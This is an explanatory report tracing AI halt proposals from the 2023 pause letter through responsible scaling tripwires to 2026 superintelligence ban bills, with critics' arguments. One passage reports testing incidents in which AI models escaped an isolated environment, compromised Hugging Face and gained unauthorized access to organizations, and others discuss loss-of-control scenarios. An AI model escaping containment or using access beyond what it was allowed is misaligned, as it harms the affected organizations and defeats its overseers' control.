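# From pause to tripwire to ban: how proposals to halt advanced AI changed from 2023 to 2026

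## What does it mean to ask for AI development to stop?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed stopping work on the most capable AI systems, either for a set time or until someone can show that it is safe to continue. In this report, a "halt" is any such stop to training or development, whatever its length or trigger.

A timed pause is a halt that starts at once and has a stated minimum length. The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

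A tripwire, or capability threshold, is a dangerous ability, named in advance, that requires a stated response if it appears in a model. Developers who adopt tripwires make if-then commitments, such as "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place or delay." Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous model from being stolen, being misused or acting harmfully. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published policy that makes further growth in capability depend on tests and safeguards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted a policy with that title in September 2023.

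A prohibition, or ban, halts development by default until stated conditions for lifting it are met. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. By September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had bills for such a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

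### What training a frontier model involves

Training a language model means setting its weights, the very large collection of numbers that makes up the model. In the first stage, pretraining, computers process enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Developers track this with perplexity, a measure of how accurately the model makes that prediction (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, use software and refuse certain requests.

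A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. The cost of chips and electricity keeps the number of developers small. The Future of Life Institute said its call for a pause addressed "a very small pool of actors" (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). Their models are also close in capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

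In 2023, most researchers treated the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, and the institute suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The proxy is imperfect because better algorithms can also make models more powerful, and a limit on the size of runs doesn't restrict them. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "scaling" to cover both more computation and better algorithms.

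### Why some people want a halt, and why others refuse one

One fear is misuse. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, gives the standard example. Someone with enough biology expertise could probably already build a dangerous bioweapon, and a model that walked a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols would make that expertise widely available.

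Another is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, argues in *Stop!* (2026) that rapidly self-improving AI could outrun anyone's ability to understand, test or control it, and that a model that took control might never give it back. The summer of 2026 provided concrete examples for such arguments. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds similar disclosures by Meta and Google. All of these incidents happened during testing, much of it of hacking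 ability, so they are better evidence of weak containment than of models with aims of their own, though weak containment is a large part of what people mean by losing control.

Competition between labs makes both dangers worse. The Future of Life Institute argued in its 2023 answers that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. OpenAI came close to confirming this in November 2026 when, A News reported, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

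AI developers have defended continuing throughout this period. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's first reason for building the technology was its belief that it would lead to a much better world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He nonetheless wants the field to slow down, and he announced a delay of at least six weeks in his own company's next pretraining run. The dispute is largely about who else would stop. A halt that binds only careful developers could hand the lead to careless ones, a problem METR raised with its own proposal in 2023. The institute defended its six-month pause by replying that nobody wins by launching an uncontrollable system and that six months is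 too short for others to catch up. That reply does not apply to a halt without an end date.

### Six things a halt has to settle

Anyone who proposes a halt has to decide what stops and what triggers the halt. It could apply to training, deployment (putting a model to use), or something further upstream. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), for example, would stop the construction of new data centers. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A tripwire, by contrast, takes effect only after a warning, ideally from a test rather than an accident.

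A halt can end after a fixed period or when a safety condition is met. The end of a fixed period is easy to determine but has no connection with safety, whereas someone must judge whether a safety condition has been met.

Who a halt binds matters because of the racing problem. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Some developers address the same worry in their policies with a competitor clause, which lets them relax their commitments if rivals press ahead. The developer, outside auditors or the state can enforce a halt.

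The least visible choice in a proposal to halt AI development is who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, development continues if models are presumed safe until a test shows otherwise, and stops if they are presumed dangerous. Ralston, for example, would require clear evidence of safety before anyone builds self-improving systems.

| | Timed pause (letter of March 2023) | Tripwire (RSP as METR describes it) | Prohibition (Statement of October 2025) |
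|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Deployment, further scaling, or both | Development of superintelligence |
| What starts the halt | The call itself: "immediately" | A dangerous ability that current safeguards cannot handle | Adoption of the ban |
| What ends it | At least six months must pass | Adequate safeguards | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in |
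| Whom it binds | All AI labs | The developer that adopts the policy | Not stated; by implication everyone |
| Who enforces it | The labs, verifiably; governments if the labs do not act quickly | The developer, with outside scrutiny | Not stated |
| Who must prove what | Labs: that systems following new shared protocols are safe beyond reasonable doubt | Testers: that a danger exists; then the developer: that its safeguards suffice | Those who want to build: that it will be safe, and that the public agrees |

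Real proposals mix these kinds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence outright, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and have that agency monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities. It also adds the penalties that the Statement lacks, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Its threshold for superintelligence is much lower than the Statement's and includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

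The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter | Timed pause |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic adopts version 1.0 of its RSP | Tripwire |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals, later METR, sets out what a good RSP should contain | Tripwire |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition |
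| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP takes effect | Tripwire, in revised form |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders introduces the data-center bill in the U.S. Senate | Construction halt until Congress passes AI safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | One company's own halt |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill, which they had announced on 3 September | Prohibition, with a pause |
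| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces its delay; OpenAI proposes industry-wide limits that move as safeguards improve | One company's timed pause; tripwire |

### One developer under three halts

Suppose a developer whose last model was about as capable as GPT-4 now plans a training run with ten times the computation. Suppose also that each kind of halt, in turn, is in force and the developer obeys it.

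The timed pause stops the run on day one, because a model trained with ten times GPT-4's computation would exceed the GPT-4 limit on any reasonable reading. The developer may keep selling its current model and working to make it safer and more accurate, but it must let others verify that the new run has not begun. The tripwire allows the run to start if the developer has already written down which abilities it could not handle safely, what protections it has, how it will test for early warning signs and what it will do if it finds them. The Statement's prohibition is harder to apply because it concerns what a finished system can do, which nobody knows for certain before training. The new model would very probably not outperform all humans at nearly everything, so the developer would have a good argument for starting, unless "development" also covers intermediate steps by a company whose declared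 goal is superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill would close most of that gap, since its temporary pause covers advanced AI short of superintelligence.

At month six the timed pause reaches its minimum length, and the developer and its critics can reasonably disagree about what follows. The developer can argue that the six months are up. The critics can reply that the labs were supposed to use the time to write shared safety protocols and submit them to outside audit, and that the Future of Life Institute itself conceded in its answers that the wider governance work would take longer than six months. The letter doesn't specify who declares the pause over. No general pause had taken place by September 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) marked the date with a call for rules. The six-month mark has no significance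 under the other two proposals. Under the tripwire, training continues for as long as the tests come back clean, and the prohibition can be lifted only with consensus and public support.

Suppose the run has gone ahead and a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, shows that the new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Tripwires are meant for this case. On METR's account, a developer that cannot reliably prevent such help must not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. Once both safeguards work, it may continue. A developer with a competitor clause could continue without them. In METR's version, it could do so because rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable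 risk, provided it had tried other remedies, kept pressing for regulation, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

The pause letter does not specify what should happen if a test finds a model dangerous. During the pause, the model would not exist, so there would be nothing to test. Afterwards, the consequences would depend on protocols that the letter leaves for others to write. The Statement does not cover this case either, since a model can be dangerous in a biology laboratory and still fall far short of superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which amounts to a tripwire inside a ban.

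Only the tripwire responds to evidence about a particular model, so it depends on how reliable the tests are. METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A pause or a ban depends less on such tests, but it would also stop harmless models.

### When one proposal can be said to have led to another

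The dates alone cannot establish that tripwires replaced the pause because it failed, or that proposals for a ban followed because tripwires disappointed. Evidence that one proposal influenced another comes in three levels of strength.

The strongest evidence that one proposal influenced another is an explicit reply. The pause letter quoted an OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and responded: "We agree. That point is now." Three years later, Sanders's office quoted the pause letter when it announced the data-center bill. But people may cite an earlier proposal for its famous signatories while acting for other reasons. When Sanders's office argued for the superintelligence ban, it relied on the 2026 incidents and on the companies' own statements that they would halt if safety required it. It said the companies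 had done nothing meaningful to honor those statements.

The next kind of evidence is revised wording, where authors change their own text. On 26 October 2023 ARC Evals edited its account of RSPs after readers worried that it seemed to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, global one. This is unusually good evidence because a footnote gives the reason for the edit, which most revisions lack. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates each version, and the Future of Life Institute went from asking for a pause of at least six months in 2023 to setting two conditions for lifting a prohibition in 2025. Changes like these show that a position moved, but finding out why takes other evidence, such as interviews or statements from the time.

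Sequence is the weakest grade of evidence that the pause letter influenced RSPs. Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, the six months that the letter had asked for ran out on 22 September, and ARC Evals published its text on RSPs on 26 September. The closeness of these dates doesn't prove that one event caused another. The ARC Evals text is better evidence, because it presents RSPs as meant to appeal both to people who want moratoriums and to people who think it is too early to worry. It was plainly written with supporters of a pause in mind, though not necessarily the letter itself. A missing citation is only weak evidence of independence, since people who influence each other in conversation may not cite each other.

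## What did the March 2023 pause letter ask for, and what came of it?

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 and less than four months after it released ChatGPT. Microsoft and Google already offered chatbots, and other companies were rushing to launch similar products. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofit groups. Everyone else who signed first learned of the letter when the institute asked for their signature, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (31 March 2023). The letter became public on 28 March, earlier than planned, because someone shared the embargoed text on social media.

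### The letter clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute began its letter by complaining that AI labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether society should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether it should automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, or risk losing control of civilization. It argued that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions.

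The letter says developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence should be well justified and should increase with the size of a system's potential effects. The institute did not propose a way to measure confidence or potential effects. For support, it cited OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit the growth in the computation they use for new models.

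The call for the pause opens with "Therefore", so it follows from the condition. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. The institute did not specify how anyone would verify the pause, how quickly the labs had to act, or which governments should step in.

Labs and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the very high standard of proof used in criminal trials. The institute cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, as legal precedent. Under those principles, systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Cars meet this much lower standard, even though driving is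 not safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

The rest of the letter describes work that should continue or speed up. The institute did not want to pause AI development in general, and it asked researchers to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Meanwhile, it wanted developers to help policymakers create regulators dedicated to AI, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, label synthetic media, and set up auditing and certification. It also wanted them to help establish liability for harm, fund safety research, and prepare institutions for economic and political disruption.

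To show that such a halt was possible, the institute listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) as technologies society had paused. Its FAQ added recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some of those experiments over safety fears, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California prohibited certain kinds and wrote rules for the rest. Asilomar most closely matches what the letter describes, because the scientists resumed work when they had rules rather than on a set date.

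### How a condition became a deadline

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and set a condition for lifting it. By the institute's reasoning, a lab that reached six months should still not train its next system without a well-justified case that the system would be beneficial and manageable. This was easy to miss because the condition and the six-month figure are in different paragraphs, and only the figure is specific enough for a company to know whether it should be pausing on a given day.

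Press coverage tended to mention the six months but omit the condition. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* for Fortune, quoted the condition in the body, but the headline called the proposal a "6-month ban". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) called it a "six-month circuit-breaker".

The Future of Life Institute made the same cut in its answers of 31 March, which describe the pause as "for 6 months", without the "at least". Its assurance that rivals could not catch up in that time also depends on the pause ending on schedule. Yet its newsletter of the same date (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) repeated both the condition and the "at least". In September 2023 the institute announced that the letter was expiring, which implies a deadline rather than a condition.

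### Who signed

Besides Bengio and Russell, the institute's list of prominent signatories included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture also signed, as did three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nobody on the list gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

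Counts of signatures differ by date. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. The Future of Life Institute's PDF of 5 May 2023 gives 27,565, and the letter's page on the institute's website showed 31,810 in August 2026. The newsletter dated 31 March doesn't fit this sequence because it already gives a figure of over 30,000. That figure may include names that nobody had checked, or the institute may have updated it later. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeated a report that the early list included fake entries for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute blamed the leak and introduced verification.

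### Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for about twenty years that AI could kill everyone, answered the letter in TIME on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he had not signed because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his view, the main danger would begin when AI became smarter than humans, and nobody could calculate in advance what would happen and when. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, and that researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

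In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years to offset more efficient training methods, which are the main reason a fixed limit loses its effect. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to reduce the risk from large training runs.

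Yudkowsky's proposal was effectively a ban, though not called one. It appeared one day after the pause letter became public and two and a half years before the Statement on Superintelligence, so proposals did not simply move from a pause to tripwires to a ban.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people already took extinction risk seriously, split over the proposed airstrikes. David Mathers objected that a very prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Another reader, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20 percent, called the plan insane at those odds but reasonable for someone who put the chance above 99 percent. Defenders replied that states already treat nuclear proliferation this way and would try diplomacy and sanctions first. One cited Israel's strikes on a reactor in Iraq in 1981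 and on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which started a war. A critic answered that neither target had nuclear weapons.

The institute's FAQ does not reply to Yudkowsky, but his estimate of the time needed is a problem for the protocols. If making superhuman AI safe takes decades, no panel of experts can write rules in six months that make ever larger systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Commenters on the same forum, under Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, also discussed the objection that six months was too short to develop the safety techniques. The institute answered that its "central hope" was for racing companies to stop and agree on how to proceed more safely, but it named no protocol that would meet its own standard. Taken literally, that standard could have kept labs from training larger models for as long as Yudkowsky wanted.

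### The quarrel over which harms matter

The first work the institute cited in support of its letter was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of ever larger language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter in a 31 March statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They argued that harm comes from the people and companies that deploy AI. They wrote that the letter ignored three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

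They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which they said exaggerate what the systems can do and shift responsibility from builders to machines. They traced this language to longtermism, which they described as a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms in favor of hypothetical ones. Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted people such as content moderators, gig workers and artists to have a say.

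Another researcher whose work the institute had cited, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, told Reuters that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen risks such as climate change and nuclear war. Kahn reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were all risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

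Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper meant only that its authors supported the sentence that cited it. In its FAQ, the institute called present harms deeply concerning and listed its earlier work on them, including its support for the EU AI Act. The letter did address some ongoing harms, despite the charge that it addressed none. Its first question concerns propaganda, and the Stochastic Parrots authors themselves approved of the clause on labeling synthetic media. But the letter does not address data theft or working conditions, and a pause on training would not have affected any product already on the market.

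The dispute outlasted the particular arguments. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described it as the start of an identity-based conflict between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and those most concerned about the future risks of powerful systems. This was a practical loss for the institute because the two groups agreed on much of the regulation it wanted.

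### Could anyone have enforced it?

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested computation as a measure, but it complained in its newsletter that OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Outsiders therefore could not have told which systems exceeded GPT-4 by that measure. Regulators would have had to force OpenAI to disclose how much computation it had used or set a threshold themselves.

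Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs Landing AI, wrote that a moratorium was unrealistic without government enforcement. He thought enforcement would be worse than the problem, because governments would be pausing a technology they did not understand and setting a terrible precedent. The institute had already provided for government action, so they disagreed more about whether governments should impose a pause than about whether a voluntary one would hold. The institute did hope that a joint public commitment would remove the competitive pressure that kept each lab going.

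Enforcing a pause abroad looked even harder. The business writer Josh Bernoff estimated that an international agreement would take a decade, doubted that China, Russia or Saudi Arabia would slow down, and called the letter "purely symbolic". The institute's reply to the concern about rival countries was that nobody wins with an uncontrollable system. Geoffrey Miller, who had signed the letter, added in the discussion Stein-Perlman started that the United States was probably years ahead, and that it had used the same argument about rivals to justify the atomic and hydrogen bombs when no other country was close.

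Some critics saw commercial rivalry behind the letter. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that the letter set its limit exactly at the level of OpenAI's best product, so other companies, including some signatories' employers, could use the pause to catch up. Musk was especially open to this charge because his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and he had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March 2023, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting and that the letter was "not about one company". The letter did apply to every lab, but a cap at the leader's level would still have helped its competitors, whatever anyone intended.

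### What happened next

No company paused. In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI therefore had no such training run to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety, and referred him to an earlier company post.

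On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, took stock for the institute as its executive director.

| What the institute asked for in March 2023 | Where it stood in March 2024, according to Aguirre |
|---|---|
| A pause on training beyond GPT-4 | No company had paused; if anything they had sped up, with vast investment in larger systems |
| Shared safety protocols with outside audits | Still to be established |
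| Government oversight of the most capable systems | A U.S. executive order directed developers to share safety-test results, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act, but the most powerful systems remained "largely ungoverned" |
| Liability for harm | Little or none when people misuse AI systems to hurt others |
| Public money for safety research, and institutions to absorb disruption | Still needed |

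Aguirre also counted the first global AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and committed to cooperating on safe development. He did not claim that the letter caused these events, and it cannot have been the origin of the EU AI Act, which the institute listed in March 2023 among initiatives it had already supported. There is better evidence of the letter's influence in its first week. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president Marc Rotenberg had signed the letter, asked the U.S. Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The institute also claimed that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics.

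In 2023 the institute had appealed to the labs first and to governments only if the labs failed. After a year, Aguirre concluded that developers were committed mainly to speed and competitive advantage, that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", and that lawmakers now had to act. He criticized even the companies that took safety seriously for experimenting until the danger was obvious and only then considering a pause, which he compared to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff edge. He named no company, but the criticism applies to the several developers that had by then published or promised policies built on tripwires.

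### Did the letter help or hurt?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, surveyed the first reactions in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* in spring 2023. He thought the letter was deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but he was happy that it existed. He no longer held that last view in October 2025, when he wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, "This was a mistake. I was wrong."

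Mowshowitz gave two reasons. He argued that the letter had weakened the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023, which he considered much better. He also said that opponents had for years used the letter as a "club" against anyone who suggested that advanced AI might endanger people, by claiming that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. He said this was usually untrue.

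His first reason is hard to reconcile with the signatures on the extinction statement. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed it two months after the pause letter, so the letter had not scared off the heads of the leading labs. His second reason rests mostly on his own experience of the debate, and he cited no particular cases from 2023 or 2024. But he did report an example of the confusion he complained of, even if the pause letter was only one cause of it: Sriram Krishnan, a critic of the 2025 Statement, had called it a "Stop AI" letter, although it left ordinary AI development alone.

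Supporters had expected a different effect. Under Stein-Perlman's post, Chris Leong argued that the letter would widen the range of policies people could discuss seriously, and that waiting for perfect timing would be a mistake because it is hard to get the same people to sign twice. Others feared the letter would seem like crying wolf, or thought it would have been wiser to wait until AI's economic effects were obvious. Greg Colbourn wanted to act while the shock of GPT-4 was fresh.

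Leong was right about the attention. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the letter, and a forum reader reported that Yudkowsky's article responding to it had come up at a White House press briefing. Aguirre credited company leaders with acknowledging the risks since the letter, but the institute's own footnotes cite earlier interviews in which Altman and Hassabis had already urged caution or admitted fear. The clearest result was that legislators and journalists could now discuss a halt, though its best-known form was a six-month pause that nobody had carried out.

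## Why did some advocates turn from a fixed pause to capability triggers?

The pause letter reached newspapers and legislatures around the world but did not stop any training runs. Over the next seven months, people who shared the fears behind it tried two other approaches. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made no policy request and asked public figures only to agree that AI might cause human extinction. Others, some with ties to Anthropic, still wanted a halt, but proposed that it begin when a model developed a dangerous ability, so that training could continue until then.

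### A warning without a request

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kevin Roose noted in the New York Times that the March letter had not drawn many signatures from the leading labs (*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

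Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely, signed the new one. Musk and Wozniak, whose names had dominated coverage of the pause, did not sign it, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted, and neither did anyone at Meta.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. He said a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The center's page for the statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, gives the aim as "common knowledge", meaning that people who take the worst risks seriously should know that many others do too. *Statement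 on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the center's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope of moving extinction further into the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

The sentence was easy to sign because it left out policy. A chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting himself. Lab leaders did support some rules at the time. Altman backed government licenses for the makers of large models, and a week earlier he and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Neither idea required anyone to stop, so the signatures show that lab leaders would acknowledge the danger, but not whether they would have accepted any kind of halt.

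The evidence that the statement was meant to correct the March letter is indirect. The statement came two months later and achieved what the letter lacked, but Hendrycks's explanation, as Roose reports it, doesn't mention the letter. He could have wanted a short text that many people could sign even if no earlier effort had failed.

### The September debate

In September 2023, as the letter's six months ran out, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum debated a halt during AI Pause Debate Week. Opponents of a pause took AI risk seriously, and most of their objections concerned what a pause would do to safety.

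In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that engineers rarely make a complicated system safe at the first attempt, so they need to find faults, correct them and try again. She argued that a pause would interrupt this process by limiting safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already make behave fairly well. She described the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of accidental pause for safety research. Researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, and she judged that much of it had misled the field.

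Belrose also specifically criticized the March letter for covering training but not chip development. She calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of that extra computing power at once when the pause ended. Belrose feared that this stored-up advantage, called a hardware overhang, would produce a sudden jump in AI ability that left nobody time to find and fix faults. At the same rate, chips would improve by only about 15 percent over six months, so the overhang is a weak objection to the letter's minimum pause but a much stronger one to a pause that lasts until somebody has proved that larger models are safe.

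Belrose also doubted that every important country would join a pause. She expected the researchers least worried about safety to move to labs in countries without one, or to work for those labs remotely, while those countries' governments tried to attract investment. As those countries caught up, she expected pressure to lift the pause to grow in the countries that had kept it.

She opposed even a worldwide pause because she thought the global authority needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She cited Matthew Barnett's contribution to the debate, on a pause that never ends. Scientists quickly lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but Germany's planned three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close every plant. The argument was that AI could follow the German pattern because nobody knows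 how to prove that a model is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions. As cheaper chips and better algorithms put dangerous training within reach of more people, governments would have to watch more of them, and enforcing the pause might eventually require something like a worldwide police state.

David Manheim, who had written for the other side, called the pause Belrose attacked a "giant straw man". He said nobody in the debate wanted a few countries to stop for a while and then remove all limits. He wanted governments to begin monitoring computing power at once and to build toward an agreement that allowed only systems shown to be safe. He cited nuclear arms control and the ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can restrain a useful technology. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not bring about a global agreement,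 and that a pause without one might be worse than no pause.

By September 2023, Manheim, a prominent supporter of a moratorium, had given up on the timed pause proposed in March, for reasons that its opponents shared. He wrote that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, much less enforce it, and that a halt by one company or country would favor the least responsible developers.

### The case for waiting for a trigger

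One contributor, who supported neither a blanket pause nor unrestricted development, argued for a conditional pause, a tripwire written into regulation. Governments would require a developer to stop when standard tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of danger, and would let it continue only after it gave enough evidence that the harm would not occur. The contributor's example, drawn from work at ARC Evals, was a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Regulators would divide that ability into smaller tasks and might require a halt once a model could do 80 percent of them with 80 percent reliability.

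This design addresses Belrose's main concern by giving safety researchers stronger models to study. It also postpones the halt until the evidence of danger is easier to see, when the contributor expected governments and companies to tolerate a longer halt. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, even if they disagree about which systems are that dangerous. No company has to stop anything it is already doing.

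The contributor conceded that campaigners could explain a blanket pause in about five words, that companies would find it harder to game, and that it carried less risk of stopping too late. A cautious threshold could reduce that risk, for example by requiring a halt once a model passed ten of ARC Evals' tasks.

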